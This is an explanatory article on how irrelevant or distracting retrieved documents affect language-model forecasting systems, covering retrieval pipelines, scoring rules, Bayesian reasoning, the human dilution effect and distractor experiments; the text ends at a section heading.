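# How irrelevant retrieved evidence distorts AI forecasts

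## How AI forecasting systems use retrieved documents

AI forecasting systems estimate the probability that a future event will happen. The systems discussed here use a large language model, a program that learned to read and write from a vast body of text. They answer the kinds of questions that prediction markets trade on, such as whether a bill will pass by June or whether a company will file for bankruptcy this year. A language model's knowledge stops where its training data ends, so developers add a search tool that retrieves recent news for the model to read before it estimates a probability. This method is called retrieval-augmented forecasting.

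Much of what a search returns does not help answer the question. An article can be about the question's subject without containing any information that helps predict the answer. If such an article changes the forecast anyway, the final number partly reflects what the search engine happened to find, and nobody can tell how much from the number alone.

### One question through the pipeline

The standard design comes from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) still treats it as representative of deployed systems.

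One question in the 2024 dataset was whether Starship, SpaceX's rocket, would lift off before 1 May 2023. It opened on the forecasting platform Metaculus on 17 April, the day a frozen valve forced SpaceX to call off a launch. The question's background text covers the valve, the launch licence of 14 April and a tweet by Elon Musk about retrying in a few days. The Metaculus crowd's forecast stayed around 0.7 until Starship flew on 20 April, which made the answer Yes.

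A test on a past question has to hide the outcome from the model. Halawi and colleagues use questions that opened after their models' training data ended, choose a pretend forecast date, and retrieve only articles published before it. They use up to five such dates per question, with growing gaps between them. For the Starship question, their formula gives dates roughly 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after opening. Liftoff came on the third day, so only the first two dates are usable. This example uses 18 April as the forecast date.

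GPT-4 first writes search queries. A prompt that only asked for queries produced searches that were too narrow, so the team added a second prompt that tells the model to split the question into sub-questions first. A question about the launch date might lead to sub-questions about the weather at the launch site or legal challenges to the licence. The system sends the queries and the original question to Google News and NewsCatcher, and takes up to ten articles per query from each. Searching this broadly brings in some irrelevant articles, which the team accepts at this stage.

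A cheaper model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, then rates each article's relevance to the question from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (most relevant), based on its title and first 250 words. The system discards articles rated 3 or below. This removes many of them, since the average retrieved article scored about 3.1 even with the best query prompts. Articles that scored 4 or more averaged about 4.4, so most of those kept were close to the cutoff. The scale measures only relevance, not whether an article makes liftoff more or less likely.

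GPT-3.5-Turbo condenses each surviving article to at most 100 words, under instructions to keep whatever would help with the question. The fifteen most relevant summaries go into the forecasting prompt. There the model works through a script:

1. Restate the question and expand on it.
2. List reasons for No and rate their strength.
3. Do the same for Yes.
4. Weigh the reasons and write down a first probability.
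5. Check that number for over- or underconfidence and against the base rate, meaning how often events of this type happen.
6. Give a final probability.

A summary that bears on nothing can still end up in one of those lists of reasons.

The system collects six forecasts, three from GPT-4 under different scripts and three from a version of GPT-4 that the team fine-tuned on successful forecasts. It combines them with a modified trimmed mean, which halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and divides the lost weight among the other five. For example, forecasts of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.95 have a plain mean of 0.725, and halving the weight of the 0.95 lowers the result to about 0.70. This method protects against one stray forecast, but it offers little protection against an error that all six share, which can arise because they all rely on the same summaries.

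### Searching by similarity

In that pipeline, the news services rank the articles first. Other forecasters search a stored archive themselves, using text embeddings. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, split a million news articles into chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), embed every chunk, and give their forecaster the five chunks nearest to the question. Lu and Zhang run the Halawi design on an archive of 17.4 million articles and start from the twenty articles nearest to the question.

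The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question is at (3, 4) and an article is at (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. An article at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. The system returns the articles with the highest scores. Salton and colleagues formalised this idea in 1975 using vectors of weighted word counts, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the only difference today is how the vectors are produced.

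Much of what goes wrong in retrieval comes from designing it to be fast. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes a method that computes all passage vectors in advance, so that when a question arrives, the system only has to embed it and look up the nearest passages. Each article's vector is therefore fixed before anyone asks about the 1 May deadline. The only test of what the article implies for that deadline is a single comparison between its vector and the question's, which mostly detects shared subject matter.

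The similarity score depends little on what a text claims, as negation shows. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get very similar vectors, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds the same weakness in leading general-purpose embeddings. This confusion is fairly harmless for a forecaster, since a report that Starship will fly this week and a report that it won't are both worth reading.

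Ranking a useless text above a useful one is the more damaging failure. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this with tables in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*. Each of their 209 queries has a family of tables, made up of one that contains the answer and several near copies altered so that they don't. The best embedding retriever ranked a table from the right family first for 67.0% of queries, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. Most of the retrievers did no better than a random pick within the family. Near copies are a harsh test, but the gap also appeared with unaltered tables, where one retriever found the right family 94.8% of the time and the right table 14.3%. Forecasting differs from these tasks because no article from before the event contains the answer.

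*UsefulBench* (Schimanski and Lewandowski, 2026) had three professional analysts label texts twice, first for whether they were connected to a query and then for whether they had practical value in responding to it, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. Similarity search tracked the first label better than the second. Halawi and colleagues had tried cosine similarity as a substitute for their 1-to-6 rating and found it less precise.

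### Letting the model choose the next query

In the Halawi pipeline, the developers set the order of the steps, and the model writes all its search queries before it reads any results. In agentic search, the model reads the first results before choosing its next query. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the general loop, in which the model works out what information is still missing, searches, reads the results, and repeats until it judges that it has enough. *TimeSeek* (2026) applies this loop to prediction-market questions. After each search, the model either searches again or commits to a forecast, and a date filter keeps out later news.

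Recent forecasters mostly work this way, with additions. In *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), several search agents work independently, then a supervisor agent looks for points of disagreement and searches again to settle them. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also open an article's full text and run calculations in Python. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) places such systems on a continuum, with agents that browse the open web near one end.

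On 18 April, an agent that reads about the frozen valve can then search for news of the repair. A fixed pipeline would search for that news only if its initial queries happened to cover it. But an irrelevant article can also lead the agent to run an irrelevant search. *Agentic-R* describes a loop in which retrieved passages go directly into the model's context, with no separate step to rate them and filter them out.

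Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's shortfall into two parts, a division that is also useful for fixed pipelines. The information gap is the difference between the best forecast possible from the whole archive and the best forecast possible from the documents the system retrieved. The reporting gap is the difference between that second forecast and the one the model gives. Irrelevant documents can widen the information gap by displacing useful articles, and they can widen the reporting gap by shifting the model's forecast even though they carry no information.

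A system's forecast can differ widely from the crowd's even when the system has retrieved good documents. Halawi and colleagues tested their system on whether Kevin McCarthy would resign from the US House by 30 November 2023. On the question's last day, the system retrieved articles published that day reporting that he had made no announcement, but it still gave a probability of 20%, compared with the crowd's 1%.

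### Five kinds of document

A document is diagnostic if it is more likely to appear when the event will happen than when it won't, or the reverse. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how diagnostic the document is. The table sorts documents by how they should affect a forecast made on 18 April. The examples are invented.

| Kind | Example for the Starship question | Effect on a sound forecast |
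|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Engineers have replaced the valve and SpaceX now aims for 20 April | Raises it |
| Redundant | Another account of the frozen valve, which the question's background already covers | None |
| Topical but irrelevant | An explainer comparing Starship's height with that of the Saturn V moon rocket | None |
| Unrelated | A report on a football transfer | None |
| False | A fabricated story that regulators have revoked the launch licence | None, if the forecaster sees through it |

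A distractor is any irrelevant document in the model's input, whether or not it is on the question's topic. Similarity search rarely returns completely unrelated documents, such as a football report for a question about rockets, but it readily returns an explainer on the Saturn V because the explainer shares most of its vocabulary with the question.

These labels depend on the question as well as the document. The explainer would be diagnostic for the question of whether Starship will become the tallest rocket ever to fly. Redundancy also depends on what the model has already read. The frozen valve would be new information to a model that hadn't read the background text. A long feature may contain one diagnostic sentence and forty that are merely colourful, so it matters a lot which part the summary keeps.

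False evidence is a different problem from irrelevant evidence. A false story about a revoked licence bears directly on the answer, so a model that believed it would be right to lower its forecast, and its mistake would be trusting the source. Lu and Zhang show that fabricated articles can swing the forecasts of small models. Defences against fabrication have to establish where a text came from, but that doesn't stop an accurate, irrelevant explainer on rocket heights from distorting a forecast.

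### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 that Starship would launch scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. It would have scored 0.49 if the rocket had not launched. Forecasting 0.5 on every question scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting their honest probability. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.25.

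Researchers in this field argue over differences of one or two hundredths. The full system of Halawi and colleagues scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd. GPT-4 without further training scored 0.186 with retrieved documents and 0.206 without them. On other questions and with a newer model, Alur and colleagues scored 0.123 without search and 0.114 with their best agentic search. Lower scores are better, so retrieval helped on average in both cases, even if some documents did harm.

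Papers do not always report Brier scores on the same scale. Ye and colleagues score questions with several possible outcomes, and on one benchmark a forecast that spreads probability evenly across them gets a score of 0.771. Chandak and colleagues use a version in which higher scores are better.

On a single question, a mistake can also improve the Brier score. If the Saturn V explainer raises a model's forecast from 0.7 to 0.8 and Starship then flies, the score improves from 0.09 to 0.04, although the model had no reason to raise its forecast.

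Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. To compute it, one groups forecasts with similar probabilities, finds the gap within each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.8 to ten events, six of which happen, and 0.3 to another ten, three of which happen. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

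AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If two events that happened had forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4, and two that didn't had forecasts of 0.5 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. If irrelevant articles then raise all four forecasts by 0.2, the Brier score worsens from 0.185 to 0.205, but the AUROC stays at 0.75.

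ECE also does not measure how well a forecaster separates questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No. Of the 500 questions that Lu and Zhang use, 15% resolved Yes. A forecaster that reads nothing and always answers 0.15 would get an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.127, but its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance level.

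## What irrelevant evidence should do to a probability

Irrelevant evidence should leave a probability exactly where it was. This follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A document that is equally likely to turn up either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, who found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o often break this rule, write it as

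P(H | E, θ) = P(H | θ)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and θ is everything the forecaster knew before seeing E.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a retailer will file for bankruptcy this year at 0.30. A search then returns a magazine feature on the history of the retailer's logo. The magazine would have run the feature whether or not the retailer was going to file, so the forecast should stay at 0.30.

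Now suppose the forecaster treats the feature as a mild sign of trouble, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds rise from 0.429 (0.30/0.70) to 0.643, which raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.39.

These errors compound when a search returns many articles. If the forecaster reads five such features and treats each as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, or by about 7.6 in total. This raises its probability of bankruptcy from 0.30 to 0.76, even though it has learned nothing about the retailer's finances.

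The same mistake shifts a forecast less when the forecast is near 0 or 1. One such feature raises a forecast of 0.02 only to 0.03.

### What a shift costs

Let π be the true probability of the event. A forecast of p then has an expected Brier score of

π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = (p − π)² + π(1 − π)

The π(1 − π) part comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. If an irrelevant article moves the forecast from p to p + δ, only the squared gap changes, from (p − π)² to (p + δ − π)². Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the expected score:

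δ² + 2δ(p − π)

If the original forecast was right (p = π), the article adds δ² to the expected squared error, whether it raises or lowers the probability. One logo feature adds about 0.008, and five add about 0.22.

If the forecast was already wrong, the effect of a push depends on its direction. When the true probability is 0.30, an upward push of 0.10 worsens the expected score by 0.01 if the forecast started at 0.30 and by 0.03 if it started at 0.40, but improves it by 0.01 if the forecast started at 0.20. In general, a push towards the truth helps if it is less than twice the size of the original error.

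No real forecaster hits π on every question, but being calibrated is nearly as good for this purpose. About 30% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 0.30 happen. An irrelevant article carries no information about which ones, so over many questions the gains from lucky pushes offset the losses from unlucky ones, except for an average added loss of δ². A push of 0.095 on every question would add about 0.009 to a calibrated forecaster's average loss, as much as Alur and colleagues gained from agentic search.

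Irrelevant articles can improve a badly calibrated forecaster's average score if its forecasts are too extreme and the added text moves them towards 0.5. That improvement would be a reason to fix the calibration, but it wouldn't show that the articles were informative.

### Why relevance is hard to judge

Every article the forecaster reads adds to θ, so a document that would have been diagnostic can become redundant. Suppose a newswire reports that the retailer has missed a payment to its suppliers, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Four other outlets reprint it. Once the forecaster has read the first version, the reprints are about equally likely whether or not the retailer fails, so each has a ratio close to 1. The right forecast is 0.39. A forecaster that counts all five at 1.5 reaches 0.76, the same result as with the logo features, even though every article here was about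 the retailer's finances.

Investors seem to make the mistake of treating old information as new. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which markets reacted to repeated company news, summaries of figures that were already public, and combinations of old stories.

A forecaster should not always prefer more varied evidence. Philosophers of science have long held that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence, other things being equal, a view that *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences* traces to Keynes in 1921. But Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this fails in a surprising range of cases. Repetition can add support, for instance when two reports from one source agree and this makes the source look more reliable.

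An article's existence can also be evidence, whatever the article contains. Nostalgic features about a retailer's logo may become more common when readers expect the retailer to close. If the chance of such a feature is 6% for a retailer heading for bankruptcy and 5% for a healthy one, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 and the forecast should rise from 0.30 to 0.34. If the forecaster already knows how much trouble the retailer is in, the ratio may fall to 1.

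Missing coverage can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the forecast is still 0.30 on the last evening of the year, and a search finds no report of a filing. The search would have found a report 95% of the time if the retailer had filed, and never if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio of an empty search is therefore 0.05/1, which lowers the forecast to 0.02. On the last day of the Kevin McCarthy question, the system of Halawi and colleagues still gave a 20% chance that he would resign, and it may have given too little weight to missing coverage.

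### The dilution effect in people

Irrelevant evidence also changes people's judgments. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment by Shanteau with two boxes of beads. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each back, and after every two draws asked participants how likely it was that the beads came from the mostly white box.

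After two white beads, the average answer was 69.3%. The next two beads were one white and one red, a pair equally likely from either box (0.7 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.7), but the average answer fell to 64.0%. After another mixed pair, it fell to 60.6%. If both boxes were equally likely at the start, the correct answer was 84% all three times. Participants were already too cautious, and the mixed pairs made them more so. By the formula above, a forecaster who gave those average answers would lose 0.034 from the two mixed pairs, compared with 0.008 for the same drop from the correct answer.

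Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley called this weakening the dilution effect in 1981. In *Accountability* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger summarise the best-known result. People who learned that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made confident predictions about the student's grades. When they also learned something useless, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved back towards the average, sometimes dramatically.

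Irrelevance can be calculated for beads, but someone has to judge it for details like house plants. Tetlock and Boettger kept an item only if at least 80% of a separate group of students called it worthless for the prediction. They also checked that the items stayed worthless in combination, and that raters did not take them as signs of an average student. In their main experiment, with 160 students, those who expected to justify their predictions to others diluted more, but also responded more to useful details. Expecting to justify their predictions made them use more of what they had read, but did not make them better at telling which parts mattered.

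The 1981 explanation of dilution was that people compare the student with their mental picture of someone who gets bad grades, and that tennis and plants weaken the match. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that a useless detail that fits the picture can therefore strengthen the prediction instead of diluting it. Albrecht, Jenny and colleagues (2021), in *The Similarity-Updating Model of Probability Judgment and Belief Revision*, note that researchers have often observed this strengthening, known as the confirmation effect.

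Alternatively, participants may assume the experimenter had a reason for mentioning the plants. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to remove that assumption by having witnesses in a murder case supply the information. Incriminating testimony alone raised the average belief in the defendant's guilt from 59 to 66 out of 100. In a group that also read about his long strides and bright clothes, belief fell from 63 to 61, but an unreliable witness supplied these useless details, and that unreliability may have contributed to the result. In a second study, where participants estimated how convinced a juror would be, the details lowered the estimate from 72 to 64 when they came from an unreliable witness. They made no significant difference when they came from a reliable one. In that version, however, the unreliable witness gave the incriminating testimony and belief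 in guilt had already dropped, so the testimony had little effect left for the details to weaken.

Weak evidence for an outcome can make people think it less likely. In an experiment on the 2010 US midterm elections that New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) described, people who read one weak reason to expect a Republican takeover rated a takeover less likely than people who read none. The researchers thought the weak reason had crowded out better ones. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022) instead explains the effect by the source's goals. If a retailer's spokesman cites only the loyalty of its customers, listeners may reasonably suspect that he has no stronger argument. The same suspicion isn't justified when a similarity search returns weak evidence, because the search doesn't choose results to persuade anyone.

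Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, used a task with objectively correct answers and found the usual gap between judgments made with and without useless evidence. But the judgments made with it were fairly accurate. Participants had overrated the useful evidence when they saw it alone, perhaps because they filled in the missing evidence in a biased way. Similarly, if a forecaster's answer changes when someone adds an irrelevant article, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the change alone.

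### Resetting to 0.5

A forecasting agent reads its evidence in stages, so the closest comparison is with experiments in which people revise a belief step by step, but the results of these experiments conflict. Shanteau's participants' estimates drifted towards 50%, but Albertazzi and colleagues report that in a similar task run by LaBella and Koehler in 2004, people who revised step by step largely ignored the neutral evidence.

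Albertazzi and colleagues then ran a larger test with 379 people in Siena. One version was about thefts in a small town, with two suspects. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a clue and gave the probability that a particular suspect was guilty. Each clue had a 45% chance of naming the real thief and a 30% chance of naming the innocent suspect, so a clue that named someone had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The remaining 25% of clues named nobody, such as the mayor offering a reward or the security cameras breaking down. Participants knew these percentages. Their pay for each answer fell with its squared error, as in the Brier score.

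A second version kept the same story but replaced the useless clues with a message saying there was no new information. A third used coloured balls from an urn, with white balls as the useless signal.

| Version | How often people changed their answer after a useless signal | Average change | Participants who best fit a rule of resetting to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with useless clues | 76.3% | 0.142 | 36.7% |
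| Urn with white balls | 63.6% | 0.103 | 21.6% |
| Story with "no information" messages | 61.7% | 0.051 | 8.9% |

Many participants in the first version went back to exactly 0.5, even when the earlier clues strongly favoured one suspect. The next informative clue generally didn't restore their old view. On average, they updated as if they were starting again from 0.5. The difference between the two stories is the most reliable result, because the plot and odds were identical and only the useless details changed. The experiment doesn't show why people chose 0.5. They may have felt less sure how to read the earlier clues, or picked the answer with the best guaranteed payment.

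Resetting a forecast to 0.50 can hurt accuracy far more than misreading an article. If a calibrated forecaster moves from 0.02 to 0.50, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.23, while a move from 0.02 to 0.03 worsens it by about 0.0001.

The two errors are also easy to confuse when the forecast is low, because both raise it. A rise from 0.30 to 0.39 after the logo feature might mean that the forecaster took the feature as a sign of bankruptcy, or that the forecast drifted towards even odds. The errors are easier to tell apart when the forecast starts at 0.80, because taking the feature as a sign of bankruptcy would raise it and dilution would lower it. Most of the questions that Lu and Zhang use resolve No, so a test on similar questions will contain few high forecasts unless its designers add them.

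Albertazzi and colleagues also simulated the effect of resets over a longer run of evidence. Their agents applied Bayes' rule correctly to informative clues and reset at the rates the researchers had estimated from the participants. Over the first ten signals, the agents that saw useless clues had an average Brier score only 0.006 worse than a perfect Bayesian's. Over a hundred signals, the gap grew to 0.088, while the gap for agents that got the "no information" messages was 0.008. The agents with useless clues needed a median of 74 signals to become 95% sure of either suspect's guilt, compared with 42 for the agents that got the messages.

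## Question-answering experiments with distracting passages

Researchers have mostly studied distractors using questions with known answers, such as who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo. They add irrelevant text to the model's input and count how many more answers it gets wrong. These experiments measure accuracy, not probability, but they show which kinds of text mislead a model most.

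### Early experiments

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, made 58,052 variants of 100 easy school maths problems by adding one irrelevant sentence to each. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father. OpenAI's models of the time solved every variant of at most 18% of the problems they could solve in their original form. This measure is harsh because each problem had hundreds of variants and a single failure counted against it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, later found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, keep high accuracy on these problems. But Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted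 by Irrelevant Context?*, found that irrelevant text in newly built problems still affected models' choice of steps as well as their arithmetic.

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested Llama-2-13B on five sets of questions, giving it retrieved passages rather than single sentences. The top Google result lowered its accuracy on two of the sets, and a passage retrieved for a different question lowered it sharply on all five. For example, without a passage, the model correctly named the actor who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, but it answered wrongly after reading about an actor called Jason who had played someone else.

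Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, kept the gold passage in the input and added other passages around it. Llama-2-7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone. Adding one topical distractor lowered that to 42.8%, and adding eighteen lowered it to 37.8%. With one random Wikipedia passage instead, accuracy was 48.6%, but with fourteen it was 58.6%, slightly higher than with the gold passage alone. Even strings of random words helped in some settings. The researchers suggested retrieving a few documents and filling the rest of the input with random ones, which started a dispute that later experiments have largely settled.

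### The distracting effect

Some topical passages do far more damage than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a way to score them. They give a model one question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to answer only from the passage or else to reply NO-RESPONSE. The passage never contains the answer, so NO-RESPONSE is always the correct reply. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model fails to give it:

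DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives NO-RESPONSE a probability of 0.9, the passage scores 0.1. The team reads this probability from the model's next-token prediction, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

The team then scored irrelevant passages returned by a Wikipedia search. Passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down. With a reranker, a second model that reads each passage alongside the question and reorders the results, the irrelevant passages in the top positions were even more distracting. Search systems promote passages that look as if they answer the question, and those that only look that way also mislead the language model. For example, one question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005). A reranked passage that scored 1.00 on all seven models gives 29 September 2007, the date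 when a later dubbed version started.

Better retrieval therefore brings in more useful passages, but the useless ones it still returns are more harmful. The relevance rating in the Halawi pipeline might have the same side effect, since it also keeps the articles that look most helpful.

Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distractor:

- **Related topic:** for a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, a passage giving his son's.
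- **Hypothetical:** a passage describing an imagined situation in which the answer would be different.
- **Negation:** a passage that mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it.
- **Hedged statement:** a passage saying that a wrong answer may be true.

Of these four, the related-topic passages were the least distracting and the hedged statements the most. Retrieved and reranked passages were the most distracting overall, although for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting passage.

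This ordering matters for forecasting because news about unsettled events is full of hedged statements. Suppose a columnist with no new information writes that a retailer may file for bankruptcy before Christmas. If the result carries over to forecasting, that column would affect a model's forecast more than a feature on the retailer's logo, even though neither helps predict whether the retailer will file. But it may not carry over, because the hedged answers in the experiment were always wrong, while speculation in the press is sometimes based on real reporting and should then affect the forecast.

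To check that the score predicts wrong answers, the team put distractors next to the gold passage. They called a distractor weak if it scored below 0.2 and hard if it scored above 0.8. The table gives each model's accuracy with the gold passage alone, and the percentage points it lost when the team added a distractor, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Correct with gold passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
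|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points, even though the input also contained the answer. Model size helped only a little. A hard distractor lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 73.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 81.1% to 75.2% for Llama-3.3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

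A model can fail to abstain for reasons unrelated to the passage, which is a weakness of the score. With Falcon-3-3B, nearly every passage scored high because the model often did not follow the instruction to abstain. The team therefore uses the score mainly to rank passages for the same question. Those rankings agreed closely across models, so averaging forecasts from several models may still leave an error they all share.

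### Reasoning models and agents

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on a benchmark called NoisyBench. It combines eleven existing datasets, covering search-based questions, reasoning problems, tool use, and questions about bias and self-preservation. Each of its 2,766 problems appears in four conditions:

1. The problem alone.
2. The problem with 100 random documents.
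3. The problem with 20 unrelated chat histories.
4. The problem with a hard distractor, which resembles the problem but doesn't help to solve it.

The search-based datasets came with their own hard distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the others, and the team discarded any that changed or gave away the answer.

The table shows results when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the model tested. The team reported the harmonic means, and the ordinary means are calculated from its scores on each dataset. The last two columns cover search-based datasets.

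| Condition | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean | MultihopRAG | SealQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 77.8 | 80.2 | 84.0 | 65.6 |
| Random documents | 70.8 | 74.2 | 81.0 | 65.1 |
| Random chat | 62.5 | 67.3 | 82.8 | 64.8 |
| Hard distractor | 48.0 | 57.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

A harmonic mean gives extra weight to the lowest scores, so it makes the drop look larger. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean fell by 38% and its ordinary mean by 29%. The team's headline figure, a loss of up to 80%, comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that scored 0.8 out of 100 on one tool-use dataset. Its ordinary mean fell by about 45%.

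The losses also varied widely between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 51 points on MultihopRAG, where a question draws on several documents, but under 2 on SealQA. Most of the scores are also higher than plain accuracy would be, because they measure the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. A forecaster can't benefit from that, since nobody knows which attempt is right until the outcome is known.

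Lee and colleagues also ran models as agents with search and calculator tools. The agents did better than the plain models on clean problems but worse in all three noisy conditions. The researchers think that agents rely on whatever their tools return, carry early mistakes into later steps, and run further searches based on the irrelevant material. The experiment didn't isolate any of these causes, but if the researchers are right, forecasting agents are exposed to the same problem.

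### Longer reasoning

In NoisyBench, models were less accurate and reasoned for longer when the distractors were most similar to the question. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the extra reasoning went to text that looked informative. This doesn't establish that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a confusing distractor could cause both.

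Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length more directly. In their simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits it has. In one version, the team asked for different amounts of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to 85–90% when it reasoned at length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable.

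In another version, the models chose how long to reason. The team collected five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. Differences in question difficulty can't explain that gap, because the team compared answers to the same question. But R1's accuracy didn't decline this way when the team set the amount of reasoning, so confusion may have led to the long answers rather than resulted from them.

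In a third task, closer to forecasting, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with the real grades. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. The participants whom Tetlock and Boettger describe made a similar mistake when they let information about house plants weaken their inferences from study hours. Other models gave mixed results, and Qwen3-32B improved with more reasoning. Showing the models some students with their real grades largely fixed the problem. A forecasting system could likewise show its model similar past questions with their outcomes, but this experiment didn't test whether that would work for news.

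### Separating topic from length

Adding a distractor also makes the input longer, and long inputs can lower accuracy by themselves. In *MUDDLE* (2026), Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues separated the two effects. They took 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents. Topical distractors were on the same subject as the source document but lacked the answer. Random distractors were topical distractors taken from other questions, so both groups had the same range of lengths and came from the same sources.

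| Percentage correct | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two random documents | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two topical documents | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four random documents | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four topical documents | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Topical documents reduced gpt-5-mini's accuracy more than random ones did, and the difference was statistically significant when the two- and four-document results were pooled (p = 0.016). With four documents, the gap was 4.1 points, or eleven questions out of 270. The other two models showed no consistent gap. The team ran each condition only once, and the topical inputs were still longer in characters than the random ones, by about 11% with two documents and 6% with four.

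Most of the losses from topical documents are smaller than the 6 to 12 points that Amiraz and colleagues found with a single hard distractor, except that grok-4.3 lost 6.2 points with four topical documents. Newer models may resist distractors better, but the two experiments also chose their distractors differently. Amiraz and colleagues picked passages that had scored above 0.8 for distraction, while Luo and colleagues picked documents for their topic alone. The smaller losses may therefore be a better estimate of the effect of an ordinary article on the right subject, and the larger losses of the effect of an article that seems to answer the question.

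### The dispute over random documents

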